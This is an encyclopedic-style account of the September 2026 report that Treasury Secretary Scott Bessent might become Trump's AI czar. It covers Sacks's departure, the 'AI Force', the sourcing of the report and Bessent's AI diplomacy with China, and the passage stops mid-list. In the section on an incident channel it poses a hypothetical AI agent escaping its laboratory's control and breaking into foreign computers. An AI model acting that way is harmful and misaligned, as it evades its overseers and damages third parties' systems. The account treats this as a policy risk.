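# The September 2026 report that Scott Bessent could become Trump's AI czar

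## The vacant post of AI czar, and who filled it

On 22 September 2026 the news site Semafor reported that Scott Bessent, the United States Treasury secretary, was a frontrunner to become President Donald Trump's "AI czar", the official who coordinates a president's policy on artificial intelligence. The story, Gold and Talcott's *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (2026), relied on unnamed sources. Trump ruled Bessent out on 25 September, and on 4 October gave the role to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, along with a new task force that Trump named the Super Intelligence Force.

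Bessent, a former hedge fund manager, has been Treasury secretary since January 2025. The Treasury collects federal taxes, issues the national debt and enforces financial sanctions, and its secretary often represents the United States in economic talks with other governments.

### What a czar is

In Washington, "czar" is a nickname for someone the president has put in charge of one subject that cuts across several departments. Congress has never created an office of AI czar, and *The White House will not say what Trump's AI Force is* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the job as a White House staff role that needs no Senate confirmation and carries no statutory authority. News organisations therefore decide for themselves when to use the title. Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), a story from the agency AFP, uses it in the headline. The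 Associated Press story on the same appointment, Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), describes Clayton as the leader of a task force and does not use the word "czar".

The Senate confirms each cabinet secretary, and Acts of Congress give the office the power to make rules, grant or refuse licences and spend money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used this kind of power in June 2026, when he imposed export controls on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as in effect a licensing regime that could eventually reach other AI laboratories, and traced the takedown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models to a letter Lutnick signed. An AI czar could have argued for such a letter but would not have had the legal power to sign it.

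A czar's influence comes from access to the president. David Sacks, the only person to hold the AI title before Clayton, could go directly to the Oval Office, according to the trade site AIChief, and so had considerable influence over technology policy. A czar gets things done by persuading the president, or department heads who expect the president to take the czar's side. This can give a czar a great deal of influence while the president is listening but very little afterwards, since the czar has no department, budget or statute to fall back on.

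A president may also give the title to someone who already holds a confirmed post. Clayton had appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee in July 2026 for his confirmation as director of national intelligence. He did not need a second vote to take charge of AI policy, and the assignment could not by itself add to his legal powers.

### David Sacks's tenure and departure

Trump named Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his "AI and crypto czar" on 5 December 2024, before returning to office, as Lai and Lowenkron reported in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). No such role had existed before, and Sacks held it as a special government employee, according to DL News' *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down*.

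A special government employee is a temporary federal official who may serve no more than 130 days in any twelve months. The status lets the government employ people who will not give up their careers to join it, and it let Sacks keep working in the private sector while he shaped federal policy. Special government employees are subject to ethics rules, the most important of which is the conflict-of-interest law (18 U.S.C. 208), a criminal statute that also covers permanent officials. Curi (2026), in *Trump's call for "AI Force" sets off weekend scramble*, explains that such employees may not take part "personally and substantially" in government matters where they have a financial interest. An official with conflicting investments can sell them, stay out of the matter or seek a waiver.

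This had real consequences for Sacks, who invested in technology companies while making policy on technology. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings after his appointment, at least $85 million of it his own, according to a government ethics memo that Weiss described in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (2025). Curi adds that Sacks also took steps in 2025 to sell stakes in some other companies. Anyone from the industry who wanted the post after him could expect the same problem.

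Sacks's job was limited to 130 days, which is twenty-six weeks of full-time work if each working day counts, but he kept the title for well over a year. *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026), a report from the technology site The Verge that the Institute for Family Studies reposted, said this had raised questions about why he was still there. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) says he did not serve the days consecutively, which explains how the job could last more than a year but not which days he counted.

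On 26 March 2026 Sacks told Bloomberg Television that he was leaving the role because he had used up his allotted days as a special government employee. An administration official confirmed his departure to Mitchell's outlet, The Daily Signal. Reuters noted in its story on the exit that earlier in March he had urged the United States to "declare victory and get out" of the Iran war, a rare call of that kind from a prominent administration figure.

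Sacks moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of experts from industry and universities, as co-chair with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He described the new role as broader because the council could make recommendations on technologies other than AI, but it also carried less authority. He told reporters that the council's purpose was to advise the president and the White House, and AIChief reported that his new duties would not include coordinating federal agencies, which is a czar's main job.

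Curi reported in September, however, that Sacks was still talking to Trump and still arguing for a light regulatory touch, and that people close to Sacks thought he was unlikely to take the job again. On 16 September Sacks told a Politico conference that any discussion of AI regulation should begin with existing regulations. Three days later Trump wrote that existing criminal and civil law would be enough to deal with bad uses of AI, and ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) pointed out the resemblance. The resemblance may reflect Sacks's continuing influence, but plenty of people in the industry were making the same argument, and Trump could have picked it up from any of them.

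The White House had not planned to replace Sacks, according to *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"* (Pantazi, 2026). His work passed to a loose group. In June, Axios listed Lutnick, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, among the people with the most influence over AI policy, along with Ryan Baasch, a National Economic Council aide who was continuing Sacks's agenda. Sriram Krishnan, that agenda's other main author, was due to leave by the end of the month. Some of the officials did not get along, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved.

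Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress, said after the September announcement that the White House had been "making up AI policy as it goes" since Sacks left. Kovacevich speaks for companies that want a predictable contact in government, so he had reason to miss one. But three months earlier Axios, drawing on sources inside the administration, had similarly described an AI team "taking shape on the fly".

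### Trump's post of 19 September

The pressure to put someone in charge grew in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies to slow the development of more capable AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk made similar calls. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Trump dismissed the concerns as a "hoax" on a call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

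He repeated the word on Saturday 19 September in a long Truth Social post. Slashdot's *Tech Industry Scratches Its Head Over Trump's 'AI Force' Proposal* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Trump began by listing supposed hoaxes by his opponents, including global warming and his two impeachments, and added the "destruction" of AI as the newest. He wrote that his opponents had first attacked data centers and, when that "largely failed", had turned on AI itself. He said his government would not hinder the industry but would "cherish it, help it, and watch over it, as it grows!"

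The claim about data centers was wrong, or at least very premature. Pantazi cites a New York Times-Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters, published that week, in which 61% of respondents and 47% of Republicans opposed building data centers for AI. Stanciuc reports that the day before Trump's message, the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for a bill on what data centers cost the electricity grid.

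Trump wrote that the government would also be "looking for BAD" and could use the existing criminal and civil justice system to do so. He was forming an "AI Force" for this purpose, much as he had formed the Space Force in his first term. He said he would soon announce an AI czar, adding that "Only High I.Q. individuals need apply!" He predicted that AI would matter more than the Industrial Revolution or the internet and might account for as much as 25% of the country's GDP.

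The AI Force's stated purpose is to find wrongdoing, which read literally makes it a kind of police, but few people read it that way. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump establishes 'AI Force' to aid in artificial intelligence development* treated it as a body to help the industry grow. Curi's sources expected the czar to be an experienced spokesman with ties to Silicon Valley who would lead a rebranding of AI. One industry representative told Politico that they could not tell whether the force would write more regulations or recommend ways to speed the technology up. These very different jobs call for different people, which is partly why guesses about candidates varied so widely over the next two weeks.

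The comparison with the Space Force did not clarify what the AI Force would be. The Space Force is a branch of the armed forces that Congress created, with its own funding, in the defense authorization act for 2020, which Trump signed in December 2019. Another branch would need another Act of Congress. Two days after the announcement, Stanciuc found no bill, executive order, budget or agency behind the AI Force, and the White House had not said whether it would be military or civilian. Curi noted that far fewer federal employees work only on AI than worked on space when the Space Force began, so there was no comparable staff to transfer.

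Trump's own advisers had not expected the announcement, according to Curi's sources, and neither had most of the companies. Four industry representatives told Politico that the sector had not been widely informed beforehand, and one of them said, "Nobody knows what the idea even is." When journalists began asking who would be czar, the job had no description, and the officials they spoke to had known of it for only days.

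Also on 19 September, Trump complained that "artificial intelligence" was a poor term and proposed replacing it with Superior, Extreme or Supreme Intelligence. By the end of the week he had settled on "Super Intelligence (SI)", which he used in the message ruling Bessent out, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). Trump uses the phrase to mean AI in general, and the Super Intelligence Force takes its name from that usage. Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a still hypothetical AI far more capable than any human.

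### Timeline, 19 September to 4 October 2026

- 19 September: Trump announces an AI Force and says that he will soon name an AI czar.
- 20 September: Bessent leads talks with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, days before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and says the US side proposed an incident notification mechanism, a channel through which the two countries would tell each other of AI safety incidents.
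- 21 September: Curi lists five people to watch for the post; neither Bessent nor Clayton is among them.
- 22 September: Semafor reports that Bessent is a frontrunner.
- 25 September: Trump writes that Bessent will not be czar and will stay at the Treasury.
- The week before 4 October: Trump hosts AI executives at the White House and says that they have signed a voluntary accord.
- 4 October: Trump names Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force.

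## What Semafor reported, and how far it held up

Ashley Gold and Shelby Talcott published their story early in the afternoon of Tuesday 22 September, three days after Trump had promised to name a czar. They wrote that Bessent was "emerging as a frontrunner" for the position, citing three sources familiar with the matter. They added that he had long played a central role in the administration's AI policy and had held talks with China that week.

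American political reporters often use "familiar with the matter" to describe a source who has some knowledge of the subject, without revealing whether that person works in the White House, at the Treasury or for a company with a favourite candidate. Three sources is a respectable number for a story of this kind, but readers could not tell whether each had heard Trump discuss Bessent or all had heard about it from the same colleague.

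The White House had stressed that it had made no decision, according to *President Trump Is Reportedly Eyeing This MAGA Favorite for 'AI Czar'* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall. *Trump could tap Treasury Secretary Bessent as AI czar* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, listed Michael Kratsios and Scott Kupor as also under consideration. Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the agency for the federal civil service. The newspaper drew on both Semafor and Reuters and did not make clear which of them had the names first. On this account, Bessent led a field of at least three.

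### Whether Reuters confirmed it

Reuters ran its own story the same day. It credited Semafor with reporting the news first but also had its own sources. 观察者网's *与中方聊了后，美财长有新职？* (2026), a summary from the Chinese news site Guancha, attributes the Reuters story to a person familiar with the matter, who said on the Tuesday that Bessent could become the new czar. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *媒体：美国财政部长贝森特或将出任“AI沙皇”* (2026), a summary from the Chinese service of Russia's Sputnik agency, mentions another Reuters source, who said no final decision had been made. The Treasury had not commented.

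Reuters therefore confirmed that Bessent was in contention, but gave much weaker support to the idea that he was ahead. Both Chinese summaries have only "could become". The News International credited Reuters with calling him the "leading candidate", but it was paraphrasing two stories at once and may have attributed Semafor's wording to Reuters. In a 25 September story carried by The Straits Times, Reuters reported that Trump had ruled Bessent out and wrote that "some had seen" him as a frontrunner. Reuters would probably have used firmer wording if its own sources had put him in front.

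The two newsrooms may also have spoken to the same people, since someone who tells one reporter about a candidate will often confirm it to another a few hours later. The Reuters story makes it very unlikely that Semafor misunderstood its sources, but both stories could have come from a small group who wanted Bessent to get the job or wanted to test how others would react to the idea.

### From "a frontrunner" to "could become"

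Semafor's headline, "Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'", was milder than the sentence below it, since "eyed" means only that he was being considered. Townhall used the same verb and added "reportedly". The News International wrote in its headline that Trump might be about to "tap" Bessent, and Sputnik's Chinese headline translates roughly as "may become".

In the body of the articles, however, the wording was stronger than Semafor's. Bolt said Semafor had called Bessent "the leading contender", and reproduced a social media post of 22 September that called him "the front runner". Semafor had written "a frontrunner", which allows for others level with him, and "emerging", which suggests that his lead was recent or still forming.

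Gold and Talcott were describing where the deliberations stood on one Tuesday. A headline saying Bessent "could become" czar changes the strength of that claim and shifts its subject to how the deliberations would end. Most readers will take it as a mild prediction. Someone who saw only that headline, then learned three days later that Bessent would not be czar, would naturally conclude that Semafor had got the story wrong.

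### The White House reply and Trump's post

In the White House's first response, spokesman Kush Desai said that any reporting on personnel decisions the administration had not officially announced "should be regarded as baseless speculation". The News International described this as a denial, but Desai's statement did not mention Bessent or say that the White House was not considering him. It applied to every report of an unannounced appointment, including accurate ones. It also fits poorly with Bolt's report that the White House said it had made no decision, which suggests there was a decision to make.

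Trump was more direct, writing on social media on 25 September that Bessent would not be "Super Intelligence (SI) Czar". His first reason was that "he doesn't want to", and his second was that Bessent was doing "such a great job at Treasury" that Trump wanted to keep him there. "Why would I ever make such a change?" he added, in the text The Straits Times published.

How much this undermines Semafor's story depends on whether Semafor claimed that the White House was considering Bessent, that he was the leading candidate, or that Trump would choose him. Much of the coverage conflated these claims.

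By calling Bessent a frontrunner, Semafor implied that he was under consideration. Reuters supported this from its own sources, and Trump did not contradict it. Trump's first reason, that Bessent did not want the job, fits the claim fairly well. The obvious way for Trump to learn this was to raise the job with Bessent, or to hear from an aide who had, though Bessent could also have read the story and told him unprompted. Trump's closing question is some evidence against Semafor, because it can be read as surprise that anyone had thought of the move. But he could have written the same words after weighing the idea for several days and dropping it.

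Part of the uncertainty is who was considering Bessent. If two or three aides were discussing him, a reporter could fairly write that the White House was considering him, even if nobody had yet raised the idea with Trump.

Of the three claims, the one Gold and Talcott made was that Bessent led the field, which they softened to "emerging as a frontrunner". Trump's message does not contradict it, because a frontrunner can turn a job down. It is also the hardest of the three to check, because that would take a shortlist or a named source who saw the candidates compared. There is some reason to doubt it, since Bessent was not on Axios' list of candidates the day before, and Clayton was not among the three names in circulation on 22 and 23 September. The field may have changed after Bessent dropped out, or the reporters' sources may have seen only part of it. The AI Force had surprised even Trump's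 own advisers, so they were imperfect guides to whom he would put in charge.

Trump flatly contradicted only the claim that he would choose Bessent, which Semafor had not made. The outcome is also weak evidence against the claim that Bessent was ahead. The frontrunner in an open field might have only a 40% chance of getting the post, so an accurate report that he was ahead would still be followed by someone else's appointment more often than not.

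### The same dismissal in Clayton's case

The White House soon gave almost the same answer about another candidate. On the morning of 29 September it looked as though there might be no czar. *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (Gold, 2026), which Semafor published before five o'clock in Washington, reported that it was unclear whether naming one was a White House priority. By late afternoon Trump had told Axios "I have somebody in mind", according to *Trump floats Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Curi, 2026). When prompted about Clayton, he called him "a good man" and the choice "a good idea". He also told reporters that he wanted to pick someone within three or four days. Clayton was in the room or close to it ("He's right here," Trump said), so some of this may have been politeness.

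On 1 October, CBS News' *Trump likely to pick Jay Clayton for AI czar, sources say* reported that Clayton would probably be the choice and that the administration was discussing whether he could also remain director of national intelligence. It attributed both points to "sources briefed on the matter". Political Wire's *Trump Likely to Pick Jay Clayton for AI Czar* (2026) had quoted the story by that evening. The next morning, Axios reported the same news in *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Lotz and Curi, 2026), citing its own sources, who thought the announcement could come that day. A White House official told Axios that the president would announce any appointment himself and that "Any reporting until then is baseless speculation".

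The official was replying to Axios, but "any reporting" plainly includes the CBS story from the evening before. Two days later, on Sunday 4 October, Trump announced that Clayton would lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

One such case is enough to show that the White House will call a true report baseless, so readers had no good reason to treat Desai's statement about Bessent, by itself, as evidence that Semafor was wrong.

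Two cases cannot establish how much weight such statements deserve in general. A denial should lower confidence in a report only if the White House is more likely to issue one when the report is false. A reader who thinks a report is 60% likely to be true should stay at 60% if the White House gives the same reply to every report, but drop to about 43% if it gives that reply to every false report and only half of the true ones. The replies about Bessent and Clayton fit both patterns. They also came ten days apart from the same press operation and concerned the same vacancy, so they may reflect an instruction for those two weeks more than a lasting habit.

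The wording suggests a stock reply. Both replies concern whether there had been an official announcement, and neither addresses whether the named person was a candidate. A press officer could send such a reply in good faith without knowing what Trump intended. Even so, "baseless" was a poor description on 2 October, because the president had praised the idea on the record three days earlier.

That remark is also a reason not to give Semafor much credit for the later success of CBS and Axios. Their reporters had a public statement from Trump as well as unnamed sources, and he had already given a rough deadline. CBS and Axios also used "likely" and "expected" to forecast whom Trump would choose, two or three days before he announced his choice, whereas Gold and Talcott had described a contest that he had opened only that weekend.

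An episode from the previous year is closer to Bessent's case. In June 2025 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that he was a possible successor to Jerome Powell as chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A White House official dismissed that report as false (Free Malaysia Today, *Bessent emerges as possible contender to succeed Fed’s Powell*, 2025). "False" is a stronger denial than "baseless speculation" because it is a judgement on what Bloomberg had reported. Trump ruled Bessent out that August, saying, "I love Scott, but he wants to stay where he is" (Lichtenberg, *Bessent won’t replace Powell as Fed chair, Trump says*, 2025). Thirteen months later, Trump gave much the same reason for not making Bessent AI czar.

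Bessent may like being Treasury secretary, and his name may keep coming up because he is one of the cabinet's most prominent members. Citing a candidate's own wishes is also a polite way to explain passing him over, whatever the real reason. Neither possibility establishes whether the White House's dismissal was accurate when it was made. Clayton's appointment confirmed the reports about him within days, but when a president does not appoint the person named in early reports, the public usually cannot tell whether the reports were wrong or the plan changed.

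## The case for Bessent: his work on AI at the Treasury

The case for making Bessent AI czar is that he was already doing a good part of the job. By September 2026 he had spent more than five months on AI policy, first with the banks, then on a White House executive order and then in negotiations with China, where Trump trusted him to lead the American side.

### The banks and Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to discuss Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks understood the risk from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. OODAloop's *Powell, Bessent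 discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks* lists the chief executives of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo among those who came. The bankers were already in Washington for an industry meeting.

The following week the Treasury was trying to get access to Mythos to look for vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model*. This was awkward, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its technology. Bessent helped calm the dispute. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, cite sources who considered him reasonable and said that private companies and critical infrastructure operators trusted him.

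Banks had also warned Bessent about payment rails, the systems that carry money from one bank to another. The Federal Reserve runs some of the most important ones. If an attack stopped them, a bank with enough money could still fail to pay what it owed that day, and the banks it owed might then be unable to make their own payments. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported in June that this threat had helped trigger his worries about AI. That was three months before Trump announced that he wanted a czar, so Bessent's interest is hard to attribute to ambition for the post.

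### The executive order and government stakes

By May Bessent was pressing the rest of the government to move faster. He had taken on an "outsize role" in the executive order on AI that the White House was drafting, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). He complained privately about the slow pace, and on 21 May the White House delayed the order again. He had already clashed with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, over the response to Mythos. Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system, and the two disagreed about who was responsible for what.

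A supporter could say that Bessent had seen the danger early and tried to get something done about it. The quarrel also shows why the White House needed a coordinator, since much of a czar's job is settling such disputes. But Bessent was on one side of this one, so Cairncross would have had reason to doubt that he would be neutral in the next.

There is much less evidence about Bessent's role in discussions of government stakes in AI companies. Gold and Talcott wrote that he had long played "a central role" in AI policy, and linked those words to a Semafor story of 17 June about Trump's advisers weighing how to structure potential stakes. Structure matters because ordinary shares would usually give the government votes as well as part of the profits, while other kinds of holding could give it the money without the votes. The Treasury bought shares in banks and carmakers during the financial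 crisis of 2008 and 2009, so its secretary would be an obvious person to consult. The link connects Bessent with the discussion, but it does not show whether he favoured stakes or what form he wanted them to take.

### The New York talks

Bessent's best claim to the job was his diplomatic work, especially with China. Guancha reported that after Trump visited China in May, the two countries agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. A senior administration official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, were "the point guys on China". In June, Bessent was one of the few cabinet members beside Trump at a press conference at the G7 meeting, where the administration and AI executives discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global standards. Howard Lutnick also had a claim to speak for the country on AI, having led the AI discussions at a G20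 meeting in North Carolina in September.

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. The bank lent them the space because security for the United Nations General Assembly was about to close much of midtown, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed the notification mechanism for AI incidents that could affect national security. He had also proposed a regular dialogue on AI safety. He compared AI to other cross-border activities and said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*.

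The Chinese response was polite and vague. Li called the talks "not bad". Xinhua, the state news agency, listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal. The two sides agreed to meet again about AI but did not set a date, place or format. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, called the mechanism an "initial outcome" that set a precedent for other countries, though China had not yet accepted it.

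Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks. Stanciuc describes these controls as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. So Bessent was asking for cooperation on safety without offering anything on the AI issue China cared about most. This meant the proposal required Washington to give up little, and it may explain China's reserve.

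### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American laboratory loses control of an AI agent, a system that can carry out long tasks on computer networks by itself, and the agent starts breaking into computers in China. The laboratory would tell the US government. If officials decided the incident was serious enough to be a national security matter, they would warn a designated office in Beijing. Chinese officials could then protect their systems, and would have some reason to believe that the United States had not ordered an attack. China would do the same when one of its models caused trouble. Bessent told Mike Allen on *The Axios Show* that the New York talks had covered uncontrolled agents and the possibility that groups other than governments would use AI in cyber or biological attacks (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

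Governments adopted a similar arrangement for nuclear accidents in 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster. This convention on early notification sets out what kind of accident a country has to report and what information it has to give.

Nobody had published such terms for the AI channel by mid-November. Public statements left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert, and the threshold for sending one was unclear, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the threshold were low, officials might miss a serious report among many minor ones, but a high threshold would usually give a reluctant government an excuse not to report an incident. Governments have strong reasons to keep quiet, because sending a warning means admitting to a rival that a domestic company has lost control of its technology,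 and perhaps revealing how.

In the same interview, Bessent said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped the Chinese realise how powerful the technology was. His example raises another difficulty, because the channel, as he has described it, would let each side warn the other about incidents involving its own models. China would therefore have been responsible for the warning about Kimi, even though an American company had received the data and may well have known about the problem first.

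### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, the day before Trump ruled Bessent out as czar. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they agreed on an AI alert system, though Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Around the same time, Trump said he did not want an AI safety deal with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

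It is unclear how firm the September agreement was. On 3 October Brown reported that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it, which is odd wording for something the two presidents had settled nine days earlier. Bessent may have given the interview before the summit, or the presidents may have approved the idea in principle and left officials to draft the proposal.

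By 10 November he was more definite. In a speech in New York to the non-profit National Committee on US-China Relations, he said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in control of the technology. Bessent said Trump himself had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

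The presidents met again in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Such an agreement, read strictly, would rule out weapons that choose and attack targets without anyone's approval. But "involved" could also mean that an officer sets the rules in advance and the machine then chooses and attacks targets by itself. No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. When Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing. The public evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is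 mainly the word of Bessent, who had travelled with Trump and wanted the trip to look successful.

Shenzhen came too late to affect Bessent's chances of becoming czar. It supports the claim that he could handle the diplomacy, but he did it as Treasury secretary, which makes it harder to argue that he needed the czar title.

The talks are also good evidence that Trump trusts Bessent. While Trump was publicly dismissing fears about AI as a hoax, he still let Bessent negotiate a channel for dealing with AI accidents. Bessent therefore probably has the kind of access to Trump that a czar needs to be influential. A less flattering explanation is that Trump wanted something to announce at a summit and gave up very little by agreeing to the alert channel.

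### What Bessent has said about AI

Bessent has spoken about AI often enough for his views to be fairly clear, though his emphasis changes with the audience.

- After Anthropic announced Mythos: a Fox interviewer asked whether Americans needed to worry about AI hacking into their bank accounts, and he replied, "You should." He spoke of a "very important calculus" between safety and innovation but, according to PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks*, mentioned no specific measures.
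- 23 June, at the Economic Club of New York: the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported. Guancha adds that he described himself as one of the key people in charge of AI policy and said that China was willing to talk only because the United States was in the lead.
- 8 September, at an event held by the conservative site Breitbart: if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", a remark that Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, also picked up.
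- 16 September, in a statement to Curi and Caputo: the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, and he expected the talks to cover both open and closed models.
- 21 September, on CNBC: the government would not give AI laboratories a "liability shield". They had to take responsibility for themselves and could "slow down any time they want to", according to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*.
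- 3 October, to Axios: "We want safe acceleration."
- 22 October: he played down the possibility that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks to the economy, as Ruberry (2026), in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, reported.
- 10 November, in the New York speech: the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple" from China, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

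His most specific views concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical values that make them work, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Many of the leading ones are Chinese. Bessent told Axios that Chinese models were "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, had no guardrails and could be imported anywhere. He also thought Beijing had not realised how powerful they were. This gave him an argument for talking to China based on both countries' self-interest, because a criminal or terrorist group could use a freely available Chinese model against targets in either country.

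### Where he agreed with Trump, and where he did not

Bessent shared Trump's irritation with people raising the alarm about AI. On 3 October he said that "alarmism without solutions" from some in the AI community was "not leadership", and that the United States could not lose its lead to China. Stan took this as an echo of Trump's "hoax" line.

Bessent's remark echoed Trump's in tone more than in substance. Trump's word "hoax" implies that the danger is invented, whereas Bessent was complaining that people who described a danger had not offered a way to deal with it. He also conceded that the country had to "prepare for every occasion", in the words of the headline to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). In the Axios interview he said that the United States was in a "hard scramble to the frontier" and needed to worry more about "resilience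 and defense", which suggests that he considers the danger real.

The two men also differed about slowing AI development. Trump has argued that a slowdown would help China catch up. When Axios asked Bessent about executives who feared losing control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." He may have meant this more as a taunt than a policy. But it conflicts with his view that the biggest risk is China getting ahead, because China would be more likely to do so if the leading American laboratories all took his advice. One company could slow down without much effect on the national lead, but Amodei, Altman and the others were asking the whole industry to do it.

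Bessent's position on AI regulation was closer to Trump's than it looked. Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Bessent told Axios that government reviews of new models were voluntary but that the administration reserved the right to step in if a laboratory pressed ahead despite safety concerns. Bessent sounded more willing to use government power, but both men would leave the decision to the administration of the day, and neither was proposing rules that a company could read in advance.

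Bessent was also somewhat unfair to the laboratories. He told CNBC that they had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world and then asked the government to take over their liability. Amodei's essay, as Pringle describes it, suggested that government support would be needed to coordinate safety standards internationally and make them legally binding. That is a request for regulation, and companies bound by such rules can still have to pay for the harm they cause. Some laboratories may also have asked for protection from lawsuits, but Bessent made the two requests sound like one.

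### Whether a negotiator could do the job

Bessent came to government from a hedge fund. His work on AI shows that he can run a negotiation and get bankers to attend a meeting, but it gives little indication of whether he could judge a safety test or write a workable rule for AI developers. For example, he described Chinese models as "90% as powerful", a figure that means little without a named test, because a model might score 90% as well as a rival on one test and fail completely at a harder task.

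His record on regulation is also open to criticism. On 3 June critics in the Senate wrote to him that the Treasury's "Wall Street deregulation agenda" was leaving the financial system more vulnerable to AI-enabled attacks. They complained of deep cuts to the number of bank examiners and new limits on supervisors' powers to act against unsafe cyber practices (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The letter is a political document, and many bank examiners work for the Federal Reserve and other agencies that the Treasury does not run. Still, their criticism concerns the defence of the banks, the part of AI policy on which he had the longest record.

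The usual reply is that a czar's job is to coordinate, and that he can ask specialists in the agencies to assess a model or draft a standard. Sacks was an investor, and Trump's eventual choice of the director of national intelligence suggests that he did not think the job required technical training. On this view, the czar mainly has to get departments to agree, keep the companies talking to the government and know what the president will accept. Bessent had some experience of all three.

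This is a good answer if the job was to be the one Sacks had held. It is weaker if the czar was to lead the search for wrongdoing that Trump had described on 19 September. Bessent's talks with He Lifeng would have done little to prepare him for that, and someone who had run investigations or brought cases would have been better qualified. Even a pure coordinator has to decide which specialists to believe when they disagree. Bessent's judgement that the government was responding too slowly to Mythos is some evidence that he could do this, but it was a judgement about urgency in banking, a field he already understood.

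## The case for choosing someone else

Someone who admired Bessent's work on AI could still have wanted another czar for two reasons. The job called for a spokesman whom the technology industry would accept as one of its own, and Trump said he wanted Bessent to stay at the Treasury.

### A spokesman with Silicon Valley ties

On 21 September, the day before Semafor's story, Curi reported that the czar would probably be such a spokesman. According to Curi, Trump wanted to move the AI debate from safety to economics by stressing the money going into data centers and casting people who wanted a slowdown as "doomers".

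Bessent fitted only half of that description. He had plenty of practice speaking for Trump, but he had made his career in hedge funds. He would have had to answer people such as Amodei, Altman and Hassabis. As Treasury secretary, he could tell them that China would get ahead, but he had no experience from which to argue that they had misjudged their own technology. Someone who had spent years running or financing technology companies might have been more convincing, and would have known many of the founders personally.

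Curi named five people to watch:

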